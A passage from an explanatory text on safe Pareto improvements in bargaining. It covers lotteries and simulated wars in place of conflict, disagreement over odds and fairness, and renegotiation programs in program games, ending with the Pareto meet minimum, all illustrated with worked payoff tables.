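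| **Aliceland insists** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland complies** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is the Demand Game again. Aliceland should insist if it thinks the chance that Bobbesia will insist is below 1/4, the same threshold as for demanding the desert. The countries could settle a deadlock over the odds with a second lottery, but they would then have to agree on its odds. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each player names a set of acceptable outcomes, so that neither has to accept whatever the other demands.

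Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often players would disagree about which SPI to use. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. They valued each SPI by a player's average gain, assuming that all outcomes left after deleting dominated actions were equally likely. The table gives the percentage of games in each category. The token games are the ones players play for themselves.

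| Method | No SPI | Only one player can gain | Both can gain, same favourite | Both can gain, different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute games | 93.6 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Substitute games with payments | 87.9 | 0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Token games | 91.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token games with payments | 53.7 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

Substitute games offer so few options that the players almost always share a favourite SPI. Payments let players shift gains from one to the other, which gives them more to disagree about. For games in which the players' favourites differed, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured what share of its largest possible gain a player keeps if the other player's favourite SPI is chosen. This share falls substantially when the players can make payments.

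These percentages probably understate the problem in real disputes, because two players with random payoffs often want the same outcome, unlike two countries that claim the same desert. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that each player knows what every SPI is worth to the other, even though that value depends on the other's private forecast of the default.

### Copying the odds of war

One natural choice is to set each side's odds in the lottery to its chance of winning the war. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties, A and B, would by default fight over some territory. They instead accept a lottery that gives the territory to A with the probability that A would have won.

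Suppose the territory is worth 1 to whoever gets it, war costs each side 0.2, and both believe that A would win with probability 0.6. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to A and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so each side gains the 0.2 that war would have cost it. The lottery is safe only on average, because the loser of the draw gets 0, which is less than either side expected from war.

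Other odds would also be better than war for both. A gains from any chance above 0.4, and B gains as long as A's chance is below 0.8. The width of this range, 0.4, is the combined loss that war would cause them. A and B are bargaining over how to divide the 0.4 they save by avoiding war, and giving each side the same chance of winning the lottery as it had of winning the war splits it equally in this case.

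Macé and colleagues add the condition that the probability of winning must be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A expects 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 from war and accepts any lottery that gives it at least a 0.5 chance. B expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from war and accepts any lottery that gives A at most a 0.7 chance. They could agree on a lottery that gives A a 0.6 chance, even though neither believes 0.6 is the right forecast.

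If p_A and p_B are the two sides' estimates of A's chance, and war costs each side c, A accepts any chance of at least p_A − c and B accepts any chance for A of at most p_B + c. Both conditions can hold only if

p_A − p_B ≤ 2c.

Here the estimates differ by 0.2, so no odds satisfy both sides if the cost is below 0.1. At a cost of 0.05, for example, A wants a chance of at least 0.65 and B will grant at most 0.55. Overconfidence is therefore most likely to prevent an agreement when the cost of war is low.

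A and B need these forecasts because they don't know what payoff war would give them. This problem doesn't arise in the Demand Game, where war has a fixed payoff of −3. With a safe improvement, players don't have to forecast how their representatives will bargain, but they must still be able to tell whether a lottery is better than the conflict it replaces.

The two sides may also misstate their forecasts to get better odds. Suppose both believe A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would cost each side 0.2, but A claims its chance is 0.9 and B claims A's chance is 0.4. A then appears to need at least a 0.7 chance in the lottery, and B appears unwilling to grant A more than 0.6. No agreement seems possible, although any lottery that gives A a chance between 0.4 and 0.8 would make both better off than war.

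### Simulating the war

DiGiovanni describes *simulated conflict*, in which the parties bargain as they would have anyway but, if bargaining fails, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They don't have to agree on each side's probability of winning. If A believes it would win the real war with probability 0.7, it expects to win an accurate simulation with the same probability, so it values the simulation at 0.7 and the war at 0.5. B thinks it has an even chance, so it values the simulation at 0.5 and the war at 0.3.

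Each side expects to save its own cost of fighting by agreeing to the simulation, however much their forecasts differ. This is true even if that cost is only 0.05, in which case no fixed odds would satisfy both sides. Their expectations add up to 1.2 for a territory worth 1, so at least one side is too optimistic, but they can still agree to the simulation.

The loser of a simulation may also have less reason to break the agreement than the loser of a lottery. Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning the war at 0.6. If B loses a lottery with those odds, it has learned nothing about the war and still expects 0.2 from fighting, which is more than the 0 it received. If B instead loses a simulation that it considers a reliable forecast, it expects to lose the war too and end up with -0.2, so it is better off accepting the result. This advantage shrinks if the war would depend on luck that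 a single simulated run can't predict.

The two sides can still disagree about the simulation itself. It needs data on their weapons, plans and allies, and each side would like to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strengths. Honest disclosure is risky too, because the other side could use the information in a real war if the agreement collapsed.

Even with perfect data, the sides may favour different models. If war would reduce B's payoff by 0.2, B would still gain from using a simulation that it thinks overstates A's chance of winning by 0.1. Either side would accept a bias against it of up to 0.2. A and B therefore have a range of acceptable simulations, and the choice among them determines who gets the gains from not fighting, just as the choice of odds did. An unbiased simulation would be a natural compromise if they could agree on which one is unbiased.

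DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent for SPIs but notes important differences. When two champions fight in place of their armies, nobody has to estimate a probability. But the result depends on the champions, so a side with a large army and no outstanding fighter has good reason to insist on a battle.

### Rules for choosing the odds

Players could also choose the odds by a general rule, such as equal chances, the Nash solution (the largest product of gains) or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (equal fractions of each side's largest possible gain). For both solutions, a gain here means an improvement over war, and neither side may end up worse off than in a war. If both sides agree that A would win the war with probability 0.6, the rules give A these chances in the lottery:

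| Rule | War costs each side 0.2 | War costs A 0.1 and B 0.3 | War costs each side 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal chances** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Odds of war** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Nash** | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.54 |

When war lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.2, the last three rules agree. When war hurts B more than A, the two bargaining solutions raise A's chance to 0.7, because a breakdown would hurt A less. B could reasonably object that its vulnerability is a poor reason to give it less. When war lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.7, both would rather give up the territory than fight. B could then gain at most 1.3 by avoiding war, and A at most 1.1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes their gains proportional to these maximums, which brings the odds closer to even.

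Equal chances are the simplest odds to agree on, since nobody has to forecast the outcome of a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that in a symmetric game, a symmetric SPI may stand out as the natural choice. But when the sides are unequal, equal chances may not be an improvement. If A would win a war with probability 0.8 and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.2, it expects 0.6 from war but only 0.5 from a fair coin.

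The players need a shared forecast of who would win a war to copy its odds. For the two bargaining solutions, they must also know what war would cost each side, which gives them something else to misstate. In the first two columns of the table, the Nash solution gives A a chance of 0.6 plus half of what remains after subtracting A's cost from B's. If A's true cost is 0.2 but A convinces B that it is 0.1, A's chance rises from 0.6 to 0.65.

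Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, questions whether a rational group would want a lottery. He considers an arbitrator who must give a single indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both prescribe a fair coin toss. But in the standard theory of choice under risk, the arbitrator values the toss at the average of the values of the two outcomes, and so can't strictly prefer it to both outcomes.

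Peitler instead proposes rescaling each person's payoffs so that disagreement counts as 0 and that person's best possible outcome counts as 1, then maximising the sum. This rule helps little in choosing the odds. In the first two columns of the table, all odds that both sides prefer to war give the same sum, so the rule allows any of them. In the third column, it gives the whole territory to A.

Peitler's objection applies to an arbitrator who has one set of preferences for the whole group, but A and B each have their own. When war costs each side 0.2, neither would let the other have the territory outright, because both expect more than 0 from fighting. A lottery can give both of them more than war would, so both have a reason to prefer it. Peitler also acknowledges that people may value a public coin toss because it treats them equally or prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring one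 of them.

### Disagreement about fairness

A and B can each defend a different rule for the odds in good faith. B might say that two parties with equally good claims to a territory deserve equal chances, while A might reply that the odds should reflect what each side gives up by not fighting. Macé and colleagues use these positions to show how an SPI can fail when A agrees only to a lottery with the odds of war and B agrees only to one with a 50% chance for each. If war costs each side 0.2 and A would win with probability 0.6, A gets 0.4 from war instead of the 0.5 it would have expected from B's lottery, and B gets 0.2 instead of the 0.4 it would have expected from A's.

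Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily lead agents to agree on the odds. Two agents can agree on every fact about a war and still disagree about whether its costs should affect the odds. Stastny and colleagues (2021) describe this kind of normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*.

An SPI lets each side keep the demand it thinks fair, but the two sides still need compatible views about the lottery's odds. According to DiGiovanni, one way the original bargaining problem can return is if the sides insist on incompatible SPIs.

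One reply is that a disagreement about odds may be milder than a disagreement about the prize. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, neither A nor B will give up the territory, because war is better than getting nothing. But each would rather accept the other's proposed odds than fight. Suppose A thinks that B will hold out for equal chances with probability h and will otherwise agree to 0.6. If A insists on 0.6, it expects 0.6(1 − h) + 0.4h = 0.6 − 0.2h, where 0.4 is its payoff from war. If it accepts equal chances, it gets 0.5, so it should insist only if h is below 1/2. A has more reason to give way when the two proposals are closer. If it were asking for only 0.52, it should insist only if h is below 1/6.

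This reply is less convincing when war is very destructive, because the range of odds that both sides prefer to war grows with the damage war does. If war lowers each side's payoff by 0.7, both prefer any odds to fighting, so they can be as far apart over the odds as they were over the territory. The Demand Game has the same problem. The odds matter only if the representatives clash, but this doesn't help much. If a clash is unlikely, better odds and the lottery itself are both worth less on average, so a country that compares the two has as much reason to insist on better odds as before.

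The gap between the proposals also depends on how the players choose them. When war would do each side damage worth 0.7 of the territory's value, a player who only wants the best deal may ask for a near-certain chance of winning the territory, while the four rules in the table all give A a chance between 0.5 and 0.6. Players who each sincerely follow one of these rules would disagree over at most a tenth of the territory's value, but would risk a war that does each of them seven times as much damage.

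## Programs that renegotiate a failed bargain

Many safe improvements depend on conditional promises, such as Aliceland promising to leave its army at home only if Bobbesia does the same. Players can make such promises by letting computer programs choose their actions, as long as each program can read the other's code. Two players who have already agreed on an improvement can use programs to enforce it. A player can also write an improvement into their own program without consulting the other player, and it takes effect if the other player's program includes the same improvement.

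### A program that cooperates with its copy

In a *program game*, each player submits a program without knowing the other's. Each program then takes the other's code as input and returns an action in the base game. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the traditional payoffs, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, players who choose their actions directly both defect.

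In 1984, the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The table compares this matching program with two programs that ignore the other's code:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
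| **Matching program** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the matching program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so the two matching programs form an equilibrium.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows more generally that if a pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, the programs that always play those actions are an equilibrium of the program game. Readable code therefore makes better equilibria possible but doesn't remove the bad ones.

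The matching program compares two texts without running the other program. If each program instead ran the other to find out whether it would cooperate, neither would finish. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention several more sophisticated ways to avoid this loop, but they use text comparison because it is the simplest.

### Enforcing an improvement that players have already chosen

Oesterheld and Conitzer use the same device to enforce an SPI. They extend the programming language with an instruction that hands a game to the player's representative and returns the representative's choice. In the Demand Game, both countries can then submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, have the representative play the substitute game without armies. Otherwise, demand the desert with an army."

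If Bobbesia submits anything else, Aliceland sends its army, and the best Bobbesia can do is yield and get 0. This is Bobbesia's *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff the other side can force on a player who responds as well as possible. The general version of the program punishes any player who submits different code by holding them to their minimax payoff.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can enforce any SPI in a program equilibrium if the default gives each player at least their minimax payoff on average. In their proof, a player who submits a different program gets at most their minimax payoff. The default is worth at least that much by assumption, and the SPI is worth at least as much as the default, so no player can gain by submitting a different program.

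The condition on the default is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose each representative in the Demand Game independently demands the desert with probability 0.6. Each country then expects −0.44 from the default, below the minimax payoff of 0. But each expects 1 from the substitute game without armies, so neither would give that game up to get 0. The condition matters more for small improvements. If an SPI raised the payoff from a clash only from −3 to −2.9, each country would expect about −0.40 and would do better to submit a program that always yields.

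The main weakness of this method is that both players must submit the same program. In the Demand Game, if Bobbesia's programmers change only a variable name, the programs no longer match. Both countries then send their armies, which is the punishment meant to protect the agreement, and each gets −3.

Players who cannot confer also have to guess which program to submit. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. Even the Prisoner's Dilemma has many such equilibria. In one, player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then gets 4 on average and player 2 gets 1.5, both above the minimax payoff of 1. But if player 1 submits the program for this equilibrium and player 2 submits the one for full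 cooperation, both defect because the programs' code differs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that although results like Tennenholtz's show which payoffs players can reach, agreeing on one of them may require agreeing on what would happen by default.

### How sensible programs miss a meeting

DiGiovanni and colleagues drop the assumption that players know which program they will face. Each player has beliefs about the other's program and submits whatever is best on average given those beliefs. The result is a *subjective equilibrium*. In symbols, player i's program pᵢ must maximise

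E[Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ)],

where the average is over the programs pⱼ that player i thinks player j might submit. A Nash equilibrium requires each program to be the best response to the program the other player really submits. In a subjective equilibrium, both players can be wrong.

Their example is the Scheduling Game. Two people ask AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot:

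| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 might submit a flexible program that chooses Slot 1 if the other player's code is exactly "always Slot 1" and otherwise chooses Slot 2. This program is attractive to player 2 because it secures their favourite slot against anyone who will accept it, and still secures a meeting with someone who insists on Slot 1.

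Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit this flexible program with probability q and "always Slot 2" otherwise. Player 1 has three obvious options:

- "Always Slot 1" gets a meeting worth 3 if player 2 is flexible and misses the meeting otherwise, so it is worth 3q on average.
- "Always Slot 2" gets a meeting worth 1 in both cases.
- Player 1's own version of the flexible program gets a meeting worth 1 if player 2 insists on Slot 2. But two flexible programs miss each other, because neither finds the exact text that would make it give way. This option is therefore worth 1 − q.

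Insisting on Slot 1 is the best of these options if q is above 1/3. If q is 0.6, for example, the three options are worth 1.8, 1 and 0.4. Player 2 can reason the same way about Slot 2. Both players then insist, and the meeting doesn't take place. The ability to read code didn't prevent this, and even made insisting more attractive, because each player expected the other's program to detect the insistence and give way.

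### The renegotiation program line by line

DiGiovanni and colleagues let players keep whatever programs they would otherwise have submitted and add a second attempt at agreement. A *renegotiation program* has two parts. One is a *default program*, such as "always Slot 1". The other is a *renegotiation function*, which assigns to every outcome of the base game an outcome that is at least as good for both players, and which makes at least one outcome strictly better for someone. The program combines the two parts as follows:

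```
1  if the other program is also a renegotiation program:
2      find the outcome of the two default programs against each other
3      if both renegotiation functions replace it with the same outcome:
4          play this player's part of the new outcome
5      else:
6          play this player's part of the default outcome
7  else:
8      play the default program against the other program
```

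Suppose player 1's default is "always Slot 1" and player 2's is "always Slot 2". Suppose also that both renegotiation functions replace any missed meeting with a meeting in Slot 3 and leave every other outcome unchanged.

Line 1 checks the form of the other program without predicting what it will do, so two renegotiation programs can't get stuck in a loop in which each waits for the other's output. Both programs pass this check. Line 2 runs "always Slot 1" against "always Slot 2", which would leave the players in different slots. In line 3, both functions replace this outcome with Slot 3, so the programs go on to line 4 and choose Slot 3, which gives each player 1 instead of 0.

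Other opponents send player 1's program down a different path:

- If player 2 submits "always Slot 2" without any renegotiation, the check in line 1 fails. Line 8 plays "always Slot 1", and the players miss each other, just as they would have without player 1's addition.
- If player 2's function moves missed meetings to Slot 2, the functions disagree in line 3. Both programs play their defaults in line 6, and the players again miss each other.
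- If player 2's renegotiation program has the flexible program as its default, line 2 shows the flexible program the text "always Slot 1", and it gives way. The default outcome is a meeting in Slot 1. The functions leave it alone, and player 1 gets 3.

In the last case, player 1 renegotiates without giving up a favourable bargain. Player 1's program accepts Slot 3 only when the two defaults would have failed to agree, so player 1 still gets Slot 1 when the opponent's default concedes it.

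Slot 3 is a modest improvement. A meeting in Slot 1 would give player 1 more without making player 2 worse off, and a meeting in Slot 2 would benefit player 2 in the same way. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest Slot 3 because both players might consider it fair enough to accept.

Two renegotiation programs can differ, unlike two matching programs, which must be identical. The players can have different defaults, and their functions only have to agree about the outcome that the defaults actually produce. The programs do need a common template, so that each can recognise the other and find its two parts. But neither player benefits more from one template than another, so they have no reason to disagree about which to use. If renegotiation fails, the programs return to their defaults instead of punishing each other.

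### Why the change is a safe improvement

Let p₁ and p₂ be any two programs that the players might have submitted, with outcome a(p₁, p₂). Suppose each player instead submits a renegotiation program that keeps the original as its default, and both use the same renegotiation function rn. The two programs recognise each other in line 1. Line 2 computes the default outcome, a(p₁, p₂). The functions agree in line 3 because they are the same. The players therefore get the payoffs of rn(a(p₁, p₂)). By the definition of a renegotiation function, each player's payoff is at least as high as it was under a(p₁, p₂).

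This argument works for every pair p₁ and p₂, so the change is an SPI, as DiGiovanni and colleagues state in Proposition 1. Players can turn any renegotiation function into an SPI this way. In the Demand Game, for instance, the function could replace war with mutual yielding and leave the three peaceful outcomes unchanged.

The argument for substitute games assumes that representatives play isomorphic games in the same way. This proof doesn't need that assumption, because renegotiation programs calculate the default outcome directly from the two default programs.

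Proposition 1 doesn't say whether one player, acting alone, has any reason to make the change.

### Why a player would add renegotiation

Player 1 can answer this question by comparing the original program with its renegotiating version against each program that player 2 might submit. The comparison has three cases:

1. **Player 2's program doesn't renegotiate.** Player 1's new program plays its default. If player 2's program treats the new program as it would have treated that default, the outcome is the same as before.
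2. **Player 2's program renegotiates, but its function picks a different outcome.** Both programs play their defaults against each other. If player 1's original program would have treated player 2's program like its default, the outcome is again the same as before.
3. **Player 2's program renegotiates, and its function picks the same outcome.** Player 1 gets at least as much as from the default outcome.

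Player 1 never does worse and sometimes does better, so doesn't need to know how likely each case is. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude in Proposition 2 that, under their assumptions, players can replace every non-renegotiating program in a subjective equilibrium with a version that renegotiates. The result is still a subjective equilibrium, with the same beliefs.

Suppose player 1 has the following beliefs about player 2's program. For now, assume that the flexible program yields both to "always Slot 1" and to a renegotiation program with that default.

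| Player 2's program | Probability | Player 1's payoff without renegotiation | Player 1's payoff with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| "Always Slot 2" | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| "Always Slot 2", but renegotiates to Slot 3 | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1.8** | **2** |

Adding renegotiation raises player 1's average payoff by 0.2, which is the value of the meeting multiplied by the probability that player 2 renegotiates to Slot 3.

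Subjective equilibrium is a weak requirement because almost any program can be a player's best choice if that player's beliefs are strange enough. Showing that players renegotiate in one such equilibrium would therefore mean little. Proposition 2 is stronger because it covers all beliefs that satisfy its assumptions, including mistaken and contradictory ones. But it allows each player to choose any renegotiation function, and two players who choose different functions may still fail to agree on a new outcome.

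With more than two players, a program renegotiates only if all the other programs do too and all their functions pick the same outcome. If even one player submits a plain program, everyone falls back to their defaults. But the three cases still apply, so adding renegotiation doesn't make any player worse off.

### When other programs punish renegotiation

The first two cases rely on what DiGiovanni and colleagues call certainty that renegotiation won't be punished. The assumption has two parts. Whenever two programs don't end up renegotiating with each other:

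- every program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit must respond to player 1's renegotiation program exactly as it would respond to its default; and
- if player 2's program renegotiates, player 1's original program must respond to it exactly as it would respond to player 2's default.

The flexible program in the Scheduling Game, as literally written, fails the first requirement because it chooses Slot 1 only if the other program's text is exactly "always Slot 1". A renegotiation program with that default has a longer text, so the flexible program chooses Slot 2 and the players end up in different slots. With the beliefs in the table, player 1 would then lose the payoff of 3 in the first row, and adding renegotiation would lower player 1's average payoff from 1.8 to 0.2.

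The flexible program uses too narrow a test, though nobody in this example means to punish renegotiation. Player 2 could fix this by making the program also give way to any renegotiation program whose default is "always Slot 1". Player 2 has a reason to do so, because a meeting in Slot 1 is worth 1 to them and a missed meeting is worth nothing. But they can only do this if they know about the template when they write their program.

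A player could also deliberately refuse to give way to a program that renegotiates. Suppose that a fraction s of the flexible programs give way to a plain "always Slot 1" but not to the same demand with renegotiation added. Player 1's average from renegotiating is then 2 − 1.8s, which is below the 1.8 she gets without it if s is more than 1/9. A fairly small chance of punishment can therefore outweigh the benefit of renegotiating. The proposition requires players to be certain that they won't be punished, but in this example its conclusion still holds when s is below 1/9.

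DiGiovanni and colleagues find deliberate punishment implausible, because the renegotiation program treats a punisher the same way its default would. In the Scheduling Game, punishment also hurts the punisher, who gets 0 instead of the 1 from meeting in Slot 1. Player 2 might punish to discourage player 1 from renegotiating, but would gain nothing if player 1 then insisted on Slot 1 anyway. Player 2 has more reason to punish if player 1 insists on Slot 1 only because renegotiation makes a clash less harmful.

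The second part of the assumption concerns player 1's original program. Suppose this program chooses Slot 2 against any renegotiation program and Slot 1 against everything else. If player 2 submits a renegotiation program with the default "always Slot 2", they meet in Slot 2, and player 1 gets 1. If player 1 instead makes the original program the default of a renegotiation program, line 2 runs it against player 2's default. That default is not a renegotiation program, so the original program chooses Slot 1. Unless the two renegotiation functions return the same replacement, the players end up in different slots. Player 1 then loses 1 by adding renegotiation to a program that already treated renegotiation programs differently.

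### When a player is indifferent

Proposition 2 shows that adding renegotiation is at least as good for a player as leaving it out, but the two can be equally good. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will include renegotiation. They consider this plausible because, other things equal, players should prefer programs that give them more chances to coordinate.

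Without this assumption, pessimism can keep both players from renegotiating. Suppose each player thinks that the other is flexible with probability 0.6 and otherwise insists without renegotiating. Each is then certain that renegotiation would never be used, so each expects 1.8 from insisting, with or without it. If both insist without renegotiation, they miss each other and get 0, but they would have received 1 each if both had included it and moved missed meetings to Slot 3.

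If adding renegotiation takes no effort, tie-breaking matters only when a player sees no chance that renegotiation will help. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will renegotiate to Slot 3 with probability r, adding renegotiation raises player 1's expected payoff by r, so player 1 should add it whenever r is positive. But if writing the extra code, or persuading a parliament to approve it, takes effort equivalent to losing 0.05 in payoff, player 1 should add it only if r is above 5%. Two players who each consider the other unlikely to renegotiate could then both have good reasons to leave it out.

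### Checking what a program would have done

When renegotiation succeeds in the Scheduling Game, the programs never carry out their default choices of slot. They calculate that they would have missed each other, and act on that result. Each player must therefore be able to verify *counterfactual behaviour*, meaning what the other's default would have done in a situation that didn't arise.

In a program game, this is done by running code. The defaults are part of the programs, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that every program eventually stops when it runs against any other. They restrict the main analysis to deterministic programs, which always make the same choice given the same inputs, but say that the extension to programs that randomise is straightforward.

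A player who misstates their default takes a risk, because the program plays that default whenever renegotiation fails. Suppose player 2 would accept Slot 1 but writes "always Slot 2" as the default to look tough. If player 1 submits a plain "always Slot 1", player 2's program plays Slot 2, and player 2 loses a meeting worth 1. The code proves what the program will do without an agreement, but not that player 2 would have chosen the same default if renegotiation had been impossible.

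People who bargain for themselves can rarely offer such proof. This difficulty also limits the agreements on revealed defaults that Sauerberg and Oesterheld study. A sealed expert report can show one planned action, while a program can show how a player would respond to each of many opponents. That matters when the default is conditional, like the flexible program in the Scheduling Game.

Line 1 checks the other program's code against a fixed template, because no general method can tell from a program's code how it will behave in every case. A program with a different structure will fail the check even if it behaves exactly like a renegotiation program. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players take part in a program game, can read each other's code precisely, and can check it against a template. They leave relaxing these assumptions to future work. Players also need to know that the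 code they read is the code that will run. Otherwise, player 2 could publish a renegotiation program and then run "always Slot 2", leaving player 1's program in Slot 3.

Some real institutions come close to meeting these requirements. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention *smart contracts*, which are blockchain programs that can carry out transactions depending on the terms of other contracts. They also mention climate legislation, where a country's bill could bind it to different policies depending on what other countries' bills contain. One bill might require a 30% cut in emissions if the other country's bill requires at least 20%, and a 10% cut otherwise. Lawyers on both sides could apply each bill to the text of the other and work out the result. To renegotiate as the programs do, each bill would also have to state what its country would do if the two sides failed to agree on an improvement,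 but governments often prefer to keep that secret while negotiating.

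## Programs that offer several outcomes, and the payoff they guarantee

Two renegotiation programs can reschedule a missed meeting only if both choose the same new time. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. They argue that players who choose such programs independently and in their own interest can secure a certain minimum payoff without agreeing on an outcome beforehand.

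### Naming a set of outcomes

In the Scheduling Game, Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, Slot 2 is worth the reverse, Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and a missed meeting is worth nothing. Suppose player 1 thinks that after a missed meeting player 2 will accept only Slots 2 and 3 with probability 0.7, and all three slots with probability 0.3. She has these options:

- If she names only Slot 1, she expects 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.
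- If she names only Slot 3, she gets 1.
- If she names both, she expects 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6.

The third option works because the programs can choose Slot 3 when player 2 refuses Slot 1. When he accepts all three slots, the two sets have Slots 1 and 3 in common, and the programs choose Slot 1 because it is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call the method *conditional set-valued renegotiation*. Their Algorithm 2 works as follows:

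```
1  if the other program also follows this template:
2      find the outcome of the two default programs against each other
3      find the outcomes that are in both players' sets
4      if there are any:
5          replace the default outcome with the one the selection rule picks
6      play this player's part of the resulting outcome
7  else:
8      play the default program against the other program
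```

Every outcome in a player's set must be at least as good for both players as the default outcome from line 2. If the sets don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

### Why the sets depend on the other program

A player who adds an outcome to her set may gain against one opponent and lose against another. Suppose player 1's program bargains harshly and accepts only outcomes worth at most 0.8 to player 2. The players can use lotteries, including ones with some chance of no meeting. Player 1 is considering whether to add Slot 3, and she might face either of two opponents:

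| Player 2's program accepts | Payoffs with player 1's original set | Payoffs if Slot 3 is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Any improvement on a missed meeting | 2.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |
| Slot 3, and anything worth at most 0.8 to player 1 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Against the first opponent, the original set leads to a lottery with an 80% chance of Slot 1 and a 20% chance of no meeting. If player 1 adds Slot 3, the overlap contains both this lottery and Slot 3. Each player prefers a different one, so the selection rule might pick Slot 3, and player 1 would lose 1.4. Against the second opponent, she gains 0.2 by adding Slot 3. If the rule always picks Slot 3 when it can, adding it raises her expected payoff only if the second opponent is more than seven times as likely as the first.

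Player 1 can avoid this gamble with a rule that adds Slot 3 only against the second opponent. In Algorithm 2, each player's set is therefore a function of the default outcome and the rule the other player's program uses to form its own set. Each program reads the other's rule as code.

### Choosing from the overlap

Both programs need the same *selection rule* for line 5. The rule must never pick an outcome if the overlap contains a Pareto improvement on it. Many rules meet this condition, and the players seem to have a reason to disagree about which one to use. For example, if the overlap contains Slots 1 and 2, player 1 would prefer a rule that picks Slot 1.

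DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that players can offset any such bias by choosing their sets accordingly. If the rule favours player 1, player 2 can leave Slot 1 out of his set. More generally, if two programs would reach some outcome under one rule, they can reach it under any other rule by each naming that outcome alone. The players should then expect the same results under every rule, so neither has a reason to reject the rule the other proposes. They still have to agree on one, just as they have to agree on a programming language.

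This argument proves that the same outcomes are available under every rule, but concluding that players would bargain equally hard under every rule requires a further assumption. If player 2 is slow to adjust his set, a rule that favours player 1 still helps her.

The main theorem also requires the selection rule to be *transitive*. This means that if the rule picks outcome x from some overlap, and the players then add outcomes that are all at least as good as x for both of them, the rule's new choice must also be at least as good as x for both. For example, a rule that picks the largest total payoff and breaks ties in a fixed order is transitive. A rule that switched after the additions to an old outcome worse than x for player 2 would not be transitive, and it would give player 2 a reason not to add anything.

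### The Pareto meet minimum

The minimum payoff that these programs secure comes from each player's least favourite efficient outcome. In symbols, player i's minimum is

mᵢ = min uᵢ(a), taken over all Pareto-efficient outcomes a.

The pair (m₁, m₂) is called the *Pareto meet minimum* (PMM). The name comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who used "Pareto meet" for the set of outcomes that give each player i at least mᵢ.

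In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Of these, player 1 gets the least from Slot 2 and player 2 gets the least from Slot 1, and each of these payoffs is 1. The PMM is therefore (1, 1), which the players also get by meeting in Slot 3. Slot 3 is inefficient, so an outcome can give the players their PMM without being efficient.

In the Demand Game with its four armed outcomes, all three peaceful outcomes are efficient. Among these, a country does worst when it yields to a demand and gets 0, so the PMM is (0, 0). In both games, the PMM gives each player what it would get by conceding everything the other side wants.

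None of the four outcomes in the Demand Game gives both countries 0, so they would need a lottery over outcomes to get 0 each. Their payoffs add up to 2 in peace and −6 in war, so if war has probability w, the expected total is 2(1 − w) − 6w, which is 0 when w is 1/4. Programs that secured only this minimum would send the countries to war a quarter of the time. Macé and colleagues write that under mutually assured destruction, two parties who would both rather yield to any demand than face annihilation will avoid it. That is right if some outcome without annihilation is as bad for both as yielding. If they could produce the minimum only with a lottery like this one, and annihilation were worth −1000 to each, they would still face a 1 in 1,001 chance of annihilation.

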